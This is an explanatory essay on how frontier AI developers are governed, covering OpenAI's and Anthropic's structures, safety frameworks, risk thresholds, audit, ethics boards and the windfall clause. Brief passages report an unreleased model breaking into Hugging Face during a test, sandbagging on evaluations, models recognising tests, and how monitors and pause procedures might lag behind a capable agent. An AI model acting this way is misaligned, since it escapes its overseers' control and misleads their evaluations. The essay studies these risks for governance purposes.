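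The business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of it, and Microsoft received 27 percent, leaving 47 percent for employees and other investors, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The foundation's control comes from a separate commitment that gives it the exclusive authority to appoint and remove the company's directors, listed by State AG Report, a news service that covers attorneys general. Its 26 percent stake is too small to win an ordinary vote on its own.

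The most unusual concession is that, in decisions on safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. If the security team wanted to delay a release by two months to protect the model's weights from thieves, at a cost of $3 billion, the board of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh that cost against the danger, but OpenAI's directors are not supposed to count it. They do the usual balancing when they set prices or lease an office.

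This duty goes well beyond Delaware's statute, which only requires directors to consider the public's interest as well as the investors'. Its reach depends on which decisions count as matters of safety. Delaying a release because of a failed test clearly counts. It is less clear whether a military contract or a decision to double the size of the next training run does, and the directors will usually decide first. If they decide badly, enforcement falls mainly to the attorneys general, who in Frazier's view lack the resources to police such companies.

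The nonprofit's board also has a Safety and Security Committee. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general gives the committee explicit authority to require changes to safety procedures. The committee can also halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. This matters because the thresholds may be wrong or may not cover the danger that worries the committee.

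The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan. For the coalition, the most important gain was the duty to put the mission first on safety. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Only the foundation's later behaviour, not a better-drafted document, can answer that objection.

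Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals. But she worries that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has made two exceptions to this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a foundation director since September 2026, attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

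The foundation also has a financial interest. It has promised $25 billion for health and AI safety, and its wealth consists largely of its stake in the company. If its committee halts a profitable model, the foundation may have less to give away. A conscientious director could believe that the grants would do more good than the halt.

### Anthropic's trust and its share classes

Anthropic was already a Delaware public benefit corporation when it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which lets trustees with no financial interest in the company elect some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original design, in which the number of directors the trust elects would gradually increase. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust could elect four of the seven directors. Anthropic's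 *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
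| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers shareholder resolutions and the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' single share has more power in this vote than all the Class A shares combined, so they can fill those three seats regardless of how public shareholders vote. Issuing more stock does not dilute that power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that the founders would keep control of this vote even if they gave away 98 percent of their own shares.

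The seven co-founders decide by majority how to use their share, so, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of them control it. If they can't reach a majority, the share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

With 50.1 percent, the founders win every general vote at Anthropic, but they elect only a minority of the board, so their voting majority does not by itself give them control of the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the two powers together as if they were percentages of one vote.

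According to Zinner, filling one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval, so the trustees can freely choose only three directors, one short of a majority.

The trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The notice gives a founder the chance to object before the trustees appoint someone, but not a veto. The founders also helped to select the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this might preserve the mission or might cast doubt on the trustees' independence, and called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

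At the time of the sale, four of the five trustee seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it said trustees also advise its leaders on critical decisions, especially about the risks of AI.

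Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. None of the four members listed is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports his view. They might still be good at recognising when executives are fooling themselves, but they would depend on other people's advice to judge whether a test could have missed a dangerous ability.

### Changing or overruling the trust

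The trust's power also depends on how hard it is to take away. In its original account of the design, Anthropic expected the trustees to agree on most changes with the board or the other stockholders. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained board seats. Anthropic called these provisions a failsafe and justified them by saying the trust was experimental.

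*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cited the failsafe as a reason to doubt the trust's power. If stockholders can rewrite the trust whenever they dislike what it does, it restrains them only as long as they accept it. The strength of this objection depends on how many stockholders would have to agree and who they are.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) has changed which shareholders can overrule its trust. By Zinner's figures, Amazon holds 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, but in Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic had planned for the employees' shares to break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). If Mowshowitz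 is right, insiders hold the power to overrule the trust, which protects the trust from impatient suppliers. But employees who also own ordinary shares lose money when the company holds back a product, so they have a financial interest in how they vote.

It is harder to weaken the trust by amending the company's charter. Under Delaware law, the board must normally approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and a class of shares gets its own vote on any amendment that would damage its special rights. The trust chooses most of the board and holds the only Class T share, so it can resist an amendment at both stages.

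In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found a similar barrier in the charter in force before the IPO. The trust's shares could be converted into ordinary ones only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. Any means of bypassing the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might govern how the trust chooses directors, was public in early October 2026. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, also called the trust opaque.

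Similar rules protect Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes to give up that status, but since 2020 the general rule has been a simple majority, which the founders have on their own. But the board would have to propose the change first, and the trust elects most of the board. So neither the founders nor the trust can drop the mission alone, unless the founders first overrule the trust.

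Anthropic has also planned for the loss of either special share. Once the founders' share is gone, KSL reports, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, which slows any takeover. If somebody who does not care about the mission gets hold of the trust's share, the directors must still follow the charter's public benefit provisions, though these leave them a great deal of discretion, as in any public benefit corporation.

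### Blocking or forcing a release

Suppose Anthropic has built a model that some of its staff consider dangerous, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release it. The company's structure favours him at first, because executives and staff decide how to deploy models. Under the prospectus, as Popular AI notes, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to refer such a decision to the board. A director who objects may therefore have to find out about the release and put it on the board's agenda.

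With all seven seats filled, four votes can stop the release. The directors whom the trust chose could do it alone, but only if all four agreed. In early October 2026 they were one short of a majority, because a director had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. loops counted three directors from the trust and three others, with a rule that the chief executive breaks ties. Under that rule, the objectors would have needed to win over Amodei, his sister Daniela or the investors' representative.

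If the directors won't act, the trustees can replace those they elected. Assuming this takes a majority vote, as appointing new trustees does, three of the four trustees could install directors who would stop the release. The model might already be on sale by then. Anthropic could still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, which would limit the damage.

If the founders want to release the model but the trust's four directors vote to wait, the founders' 50.1 percent does not help them much. It elects only the other three directors, and shareholders cannot normally order a board to make a management decision. The founders would have to overrule the trust, which on Mowshowitz's reading takes the employees' votes as well as those of at least four founders. Public investors would matter only if the founders could not reach a majority, because the founders' share would then follow the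 public's vote.

The trust's four directors could even force the release of a model they thought the world needed. If the founders wanted to hold it back, the directors could dismiss the chief executive and appoint one who would release it. The trust exists to help the company balance its goals, which can mean releasing a model as well as holding one back.

OpenAI has a clearer procedure. A group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can halt the release. To go ahead anyway, Altman would have to convince the committee or persuade the foundation's board to change who sits on it, as boards normally can with their own committees. The other shareholders own 74 percent of the company but cannot settle the matter by voting.

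On paper, the body overseeing OpenAI's mission is better placed than Anthropic's trust to stop a particular model, but the trust has less to gain from profit. A developer could combine these advantages by giving a body with no financial stake in the company an explicit veto over releases and its own technical staff. Anthropic's trust already has a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and a company could extend that right to every major release.

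### How other developers are organised

Most of the other large developers have no mission guardian at all.

| Developer | Legal form | Who controls the board | Binding public mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes | None |
| Meta | Ordinary listed company | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | None |
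| xAI | Founded as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023; now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | None since 2024 |
| DeepSeek | Chinese limited company that grew out of a hedge fund | Liang Wenfeng, its founder | None of its own |

China's company law requires every company to consider its employees, its consumers and the public interest, but it does not create a body like Anthropic's trust to hold companies to this duty. Benefit corporation status also guarantees little by itself. xAI gave up that status about a year after its founding, and it had no such body to object.

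Outside investors are weak in all four companies because founders hold the decisive votes. Page or Zuckerberg could delay a dangerous model for a year despite investors' complaints, but nobody inside the company could overrule him if he wanted to release it. Investors' appetite for risk is therefore only part of the problem, since a founder may take risks for his own reasons, such as wanting to be first. Anthropic's design at least divides power between its founders and a body that can outvote them on the board.

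Anthropic's IPO suggests that investors will pay for a structure they can't control, although OpenAI's experience with the profit cap had suggested they would not. Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they generally could not affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote". It still raised about $107 billion from the public and private sales together, before the underwriters took up extra shares, and the price rose from $83 to $88.91 by the end of that Friday, according to Zinner. Investors may have decided that a strong guardian doesn't threaten their returns. They may also doubt that it will ever do anything expensive. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the IPO to put the structure under increasing pressure.

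## Setting limits on risk in advance: thresholds, ethics boards and audit

OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release directly, and Anthropic's trustees can stop one by replacing directors. Neither company's legal form specifies how dangerous a model must be before they should do so. Specialists in risk management want companies to set that threshold in advance and appoint people to check that they keep to it.

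### Why fix the limits beforehand

Suppose a developer has finished a model that cost $3 billion, and a rival will launch within days. In one safety test, the model broke into a copy of a power company's network in 2 of 50 tries, and the testers disagree about whether the copy was realistic. Everyone deciding whether to release the model would like to dismiss the result, and most of them own shares in the company. If they had agreed a year earlier that more than one successful break-in would require another month of tests, they would have much less to argue about.

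People who expect to judge badly later have a good reason to decide now. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and the political theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard model of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the timing of risk work. It calls for developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when they are not under pressure to meet a release date and still have time to build strong security.

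In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster became more doubtful about applying the story of Ulysses to a society, because a society has nobody outside it to hold it to its commitments, and people who write constitutions often want to bind others more than themselves. A company has a similar problem, since the executives who set its risk limits can usually change them.

The second ethical idea is precaution, which means acting against a serious danger before anyone has proved it is real. Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a general rule of precaution forbids everything, because every choice carries some danger. Withholding a model, for example, might delay a medical cure. Developers partly avoid this problem by applying precaution only to a short list of dangers.

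OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves the closest attention for abilities that meet five criteria. The ability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three abilities qualified: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research.

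OpenAI removed persuasion from its short list of risks in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria, and now handles it through other policies. The emotional dependence on assistants that worried Gabriel and colleagues would probably fail the last criterion, since it builds up slowly and people may recover from it. A board that relied only on a safety framework would therefore have no limits for harms of this kind.

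### The steps of a safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI abilities trigger which safeguards, and on who decides. OpenAI's current framework is its second version, from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on December 2. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Developers follow roughly the same steps under all three, and OpenAI's treatment of cyberattacks is a good example.

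OpenAI's staff write a "threat model" that describes how a model's ability could lead to severe harm. For example, attackers now need skilled people for each difficult cyberattack, but a capable model could let them run hundreds at once.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them. High models need safeguards before release, while Critical models need them during development. For Critical models, the 2025 text also calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be sufficient.

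Thresholds for AI research are harder to define. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that, for several months, produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. A company might be able to confirm that progress has sped up only after months at the faster pace, and OpenAI calls its own measure a lagging indicator.

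OpenAI's staff run automated tests with pass marks set in advance. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined criminal would try to get the same. The company treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because someone may later find a better way to use it. Testers also have to allow for "sandbagging", when a model does worse on a test than it could. If the results are unclear, they can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the test results along with the other evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.

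OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and against a "misaligned" model, one that pursues harmful ends of its own. It can monitor users' requests, train the model to refuse harmful ones, or restrict access to customers it has checked. To guard against a misaligned model, it can cut off the model's internet access, have another AI monitor it, or require a person to approve each action. Staff must say how they will measure whether each safeguard works and what result would be good enough.

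OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all keep final decisions about risk inside the company. At OpenAI, Altman or his designee decides unless the board steps in. They also appoint the Safety Advisory Group's members for one-year terms, choose its chair and may act without waiting for its advice. Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision together. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in the current version as similar. Google DeepMind requires an "appropriate corporate governance body" to accept a written safety argument before general release, but the company can choose which body that is.

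**Recording.** OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons for major releases, with some redactions, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's advice. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers its legal duties and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment as a series of claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It then lists ways the case could be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude, Anthropic's own model, also reviewed the assessment, but the outside human reviewers matter more because a model with something to hide would be a bad judge of that case.

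### Limits that depend on rivals

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

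Under the industry standard, the developer of a model that could automate AI research should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises less on its own: ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports. It commits to the higher standard only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting it too. It argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

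OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These clauses openly allow for competition, but they give up much of the benefit of deciding beforehand, because a company can set aside its limits when a rival begins to gain on it. The people who judge whether the rival is careless also want to release the model.

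Anthropic has added public goals with deadlines, which it grades openly but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, set in February 2026, was to build an in-house method for breaking its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by January 2027. The method had to be as effective as the hundreds of outsiders in the company's reward programme. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete in October 2026. Such goals can encourage a company to make progress, but missing one doesn't stop a release.

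### From a tolerated risk to a required safeguard

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and Anthropic asks for a "strong argument". Neither phrase gives a probability. Two directors could agree about every test and still disagree about whether to release a model, because one would accept a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and the other only 1 in 10,000.

Campos and colleagues propose setting a numerical limit on risk in advance, as aviation does. The American aviation regulator allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. They think regulators should set the limit for AI through a democratic process. Until that happens, each developer should consult the public, choose its own "risk tolerance" and write it down, which no developer had done when they were writing.

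The developer then translates the tolerance into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the danger, usually a model's score on a set of tasks. A key control indicator is a proxy for the strength of the safeguards. Once the risk indicator passes a certain level, the control indicator has to reach a matching one. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, must maintain a stated level of security to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1 percent.

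They do not derive that rule, but a simple calculation can. The 1 percent tolerance and the 60 percent score come from their fictional example, and the other figures are invented. In this calculation, experts estimate that 20 criminal groups a year will try to use the model for an attack on that scale. To keep the total risk at 1 percent, each attempt may have at most a 0.05 percent chance of success, or 1 in 2,000. The experts judge that a model scoring about 60 percent gives a group that chance, so 60 percent becomes the capability threshold. Models that score higher need safeguards that stop some of the attempts.

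| Model's score | Chance of success per attempt, without safeguards | Expected disasters a year from 20 attempts | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.05% | 0.01 | None |
| 75% | 0.5% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 90% | 2% | 0.4 | 97.5% |

Suppose the new model scores 75 percent, and hired attackers find that its safeguards stop only 80 percent of attempts. Four groups a year would get through, each with a 0.5 percent chance of success, which makes the yearly risk about 2 percent, twice the tolerance. The company has to improve the safeguards or hold the model back. It must not decide after seeing the result that 2 percent was acceptable all along.

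Safeguards on the product don't protect against a thief who copies the model's weights. Campos and colleagues treat the risk tolerance as a budget, so the company could set aside 0.2 of its 1 percentage point for theft. If a thief would have a 10 percent chance of causing the disaster within a year, the yearly chance of theft must be no more than 2 percent. The remaining 0.8 of a point covers misuse of the product, so the safeguards must stop 92 percent of attempts instead of 90.

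The weak point is that nobody knows how many groups will try. If 60 try instead of 20, safeguards that stop 90 percent of attempts leave a risk of about 3 percent. Campos and colleagues concede that linking test scores to real harm in this way is still difficult, and suggest surveying experts before release and recording actual incidents afterwards. The exercise still seems worth doing, because directors can examine a disagreement about whether 20 or 60 groups will try much more easily than one about the word "sufficiently".

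Stronger models are harder to assess. Once a model is plainly able to cause a disaster, more tests of its ability prove nothing useful, and the developer needs positive evidence that the model won't cause one. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that could provide strong evidence of this for large language models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, still describes full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments of the kind nuclear operators write) as something to build towards. OpenAI wants structured safety documents in place before any frontier training run continues, if the run uses reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards).

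### People who can make the limits hold

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) proposes that AI companies adopt the three lines of defense, an arrangement that became popular with banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The first line is the people who build the product and manage its risks from day to day. At an AI company these would be research leads and product managers, under the chief technology or scientific officer. The second line is risk specialists who help and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

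For the invented 75 percent model, the product team would run the tests and build the safeguards. Someone in the second line might ask why the hired attackers had only three days. An auditor might later discover that the team had tested a version without internet access, and that the true score was higher.

Campos and colleagues propose that every major risk have an owner, a named senior manager who decides what to do about it. They would also appoint a chief risk officer, who runs the risk management process but owns none of the risks. An executive who has promised customers a model by June is badly placed to advise the company on whether it will be safe to release by then. Schuett would have the chief risk officer report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive, so that a chief executive who dislikes the advice can't keep it from the directors.

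Internal auditors need a mandate to investigate any process in the company and direct access to the board's audit committee. The New York Stock Exchange already requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but financial auditors may not know how to judge a test of a model's hacking ability, so Campos and colleagues also want outside specialists. A company that adopts AI could use the same arrangement on a smaller scale. For example, a bank's auditors could check whether the staff assigned to review an AI system's loan decisions ever overturn one.

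Most large organisations use the three lines. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 percent of those who knew the scheme said their employer followed it. Yet Schuett found no good study of whether the scheme reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of chief auditors at 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the study was small and measured what managers believed. Banks that had all three lines still had scandals, perhaps because they ran them badly.

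Critics of the scheme have said that companies reward the first line for taking risks, and that the second line is too close to the first and often lacks the skill to challenge it. This lack of skill is a particular problem for an AI developer, because many of the people who understand its newest model are building it. The second line may also see only what the first chooses to show it. Having three lines can also create a false sense of security, because each can assume that another has checked.

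In a later article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that auditors could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also admitted that audit slows work down, that senior managers may capture it, and that its success depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. If the chief executive sets the head auditor's budget and bonus, for example, the auditor may learn to avoid unwelcome questions. The board can reduce this danger by making those decisions itself, unless managers have captured the board too.

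### Designing an ethics board

An ethics board could bring in people whose careers don't depend on the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices a company has to make, and past failures show why each one matters.

The first step in designing an ethics board is to decide what it will do. It might advise the directors, oversee releases, review the company's risk management or take reports from whistleblowers. The board needs philosophers and lawyers if it interprets ethical principles, and people who can understand test reports if it rules on releases.

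An ethics board can be internal to the company or legally separate from it. An internal board is cheap and has easy access to confidential information, but management can abolish it. Meta put its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on its platforms, into a separate entity funded through a trust, so that the company could not simply stop paying when it disliked a ruling.

An ethics board's members must be competent and acceptable to both staff and the public. Google announced an outside AI council in 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after employees protested against one of its members.

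The decision rule covers how members vote and whether the company must follow their decisions. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that could only advise. A majority of the board opposed a trial of Taser-armed drones for the police. In 2022 the company nevertheless announced plans to develop such drones for use against school shootings, and nine members resigned. The resignations embarrassed Axon, which paused the project, but members who have resigned cannot put pressure on a company that way again.

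Of the choices a company makes in designing an ethics board, the board's resources are the easiest to neglect. A board with a binding veto over releases is weak if it meets four times a year, has no staff and learns about a model from the team that wants to sell it. To use the veto well, it would need its own budget and the right to see the raw test results.

### Models that stay inside the company

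Many of these checks start when a company wants to release a model. But employees often use a new model for months before customers do, with fewer restrictions and more access to the company's own systems. During that time, thieves could steal the model, or it could act against its makers' wishes. The company could also use it to gain economic or political power without the public or governments knowing it exists.

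OpenAI's 2025 framework partly covers this. It applies to agents for internal use if they are a substantial advance, and it requires safeguards against misalignment before staff use a model with High cyber ability on a large scale. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment and a system for monitoring what its models do for staff. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. These controls most directly address the fear of secret power, but they are among the standards that Anthropic does not promise to meet unilaterally.

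During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. This is a serious weakness in any system of thresholds, because a company that chooses safeguards based on an estimate of a model's abilities will lack safeguards it needs if the estimate is too low.

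A second warning came from Astra, another model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company designated it Critical on September 1 because of its cyber abilities, the first time it had given any model that designation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company had already paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold.

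OpenAI also began to monitor all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at or above a certain level of ability use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches.

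A company that accepts such a cost is taking the danger seriously. But up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause, and an agent that can break into well-defended systems may need less time than that. The monitoring therefore has to be combined with strict isolation from the internet, which OpenAI tightened at the same time.

Outsiders find it hard to check how AI companies manage risk. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules about publication. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry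 it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. An assessor who sees only what the company selects has the same problem as an internal risk team that relies on the teams it oversees for its information.

Internal rules matter most when a developer holds its best models back. On November 30, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause keeps the models away from criminals who would have used the product, but it does not by itself stop thieves, employees or the models themselves from doing harm. A board in this position could treat a new model's first day working on the company's own code as a release. Before that day, the directors would want to know what the model can access, who is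 watching it and who may switch it off.

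## Widening whose interests count: the public, and possibly AI systems

Supporters of a wider approach want the people AGI affects to get part of the money it earns and to have a say in how companies build and use it. They think good intentions inside the company are not enough, because even with careful directors, strict thresholds and honest auditors, a handful of people would still decide for billions who never chose them. Some of those billions may lose work to the company's products, and all of them share the danger if a release goes wrong.

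The argument for giving the public a say comes from democratic theory. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl discussed the principle of affected interests, under which everyone affected by a decision has a right to take part in it. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that nobody lives by such a rule. When four men propose to the same woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them, but the five do not vote on it. His example works because the suitors have no right to marry her. People do have a right to their lives and property, which a developer puts at risk when it accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The principle therefore seems strong for risks that a company imposes on outsiders. It is weaker for bookkeepers whose clients switch to a cheaper program, since people routinely lose clients to ordinary competition.

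The claim to a share of the money applies better to the bookkeepers. If AI could outperform them at any job they might retrain for, they would be out of work through no fault of their own. The public has also helped pay for AI by funding basic research and educating engineers. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that generative AI gets much of its value from training data that people produced over centuries.

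### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract that a company would sign before it had any serious prospect of enormous profits. The company would promise to give away a share of its yearly profit, and that share would rise as the profit grew relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. General economic growth alone would therefore not trigger the promise. In the paper's worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

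| Profit as a share of world output | Rate given away | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company gives away almost 10 percent of its pre-tax profit. The rates are marginal, as in an income tax, so earning another dollar always leaves the company better off.

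World output is now roughly $120 trillion. Under these brackets, a company would owe nothing until its annual profit passed about $120 billion, and the 20 percent rate would begin at about $1.2 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned. The clause would so do almost nothing for people who lose their jobs before some company makes profits on that scale. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this because they designed the clause for a narrow set of unlikely futures.

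That unlikelihood was also their main argument for why a company might sign. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of the proposal, supposes that a company has a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and would then pay $488 billion every year for ever. It puts the cost of the promise, discounted at 10 percent a year, at about $650 million in 2010 dollars. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away $446.7 million in cash that year, or about $414 million in 2010 dollars. They argue that the promise would also be lawful, because an American court would judge it by its likely cost when the directors made it. Stock options work similarly. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that later earned him more than $5 billion, which would have been absurd pay for a company then worth $100 million.

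This argument gets weaker every year. If the chance of a windfall is 10 percent instead of 1, the same promise costs $6.5 billion, and it costs more if the windfall comes before 2060. The developers most likely to owe something now have the most to lose by agreeing. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as their prospects improved.

### Avoiding and enforcing the promise

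A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars has a strong incentive to avoid paying. It might book the profit in a subsidiary that never signed the clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group. It might also pay the money to shareholders as dividends before the payment was due, but dividends may come only from what remains after a company's liabilities, and a binding clause would be a liability.

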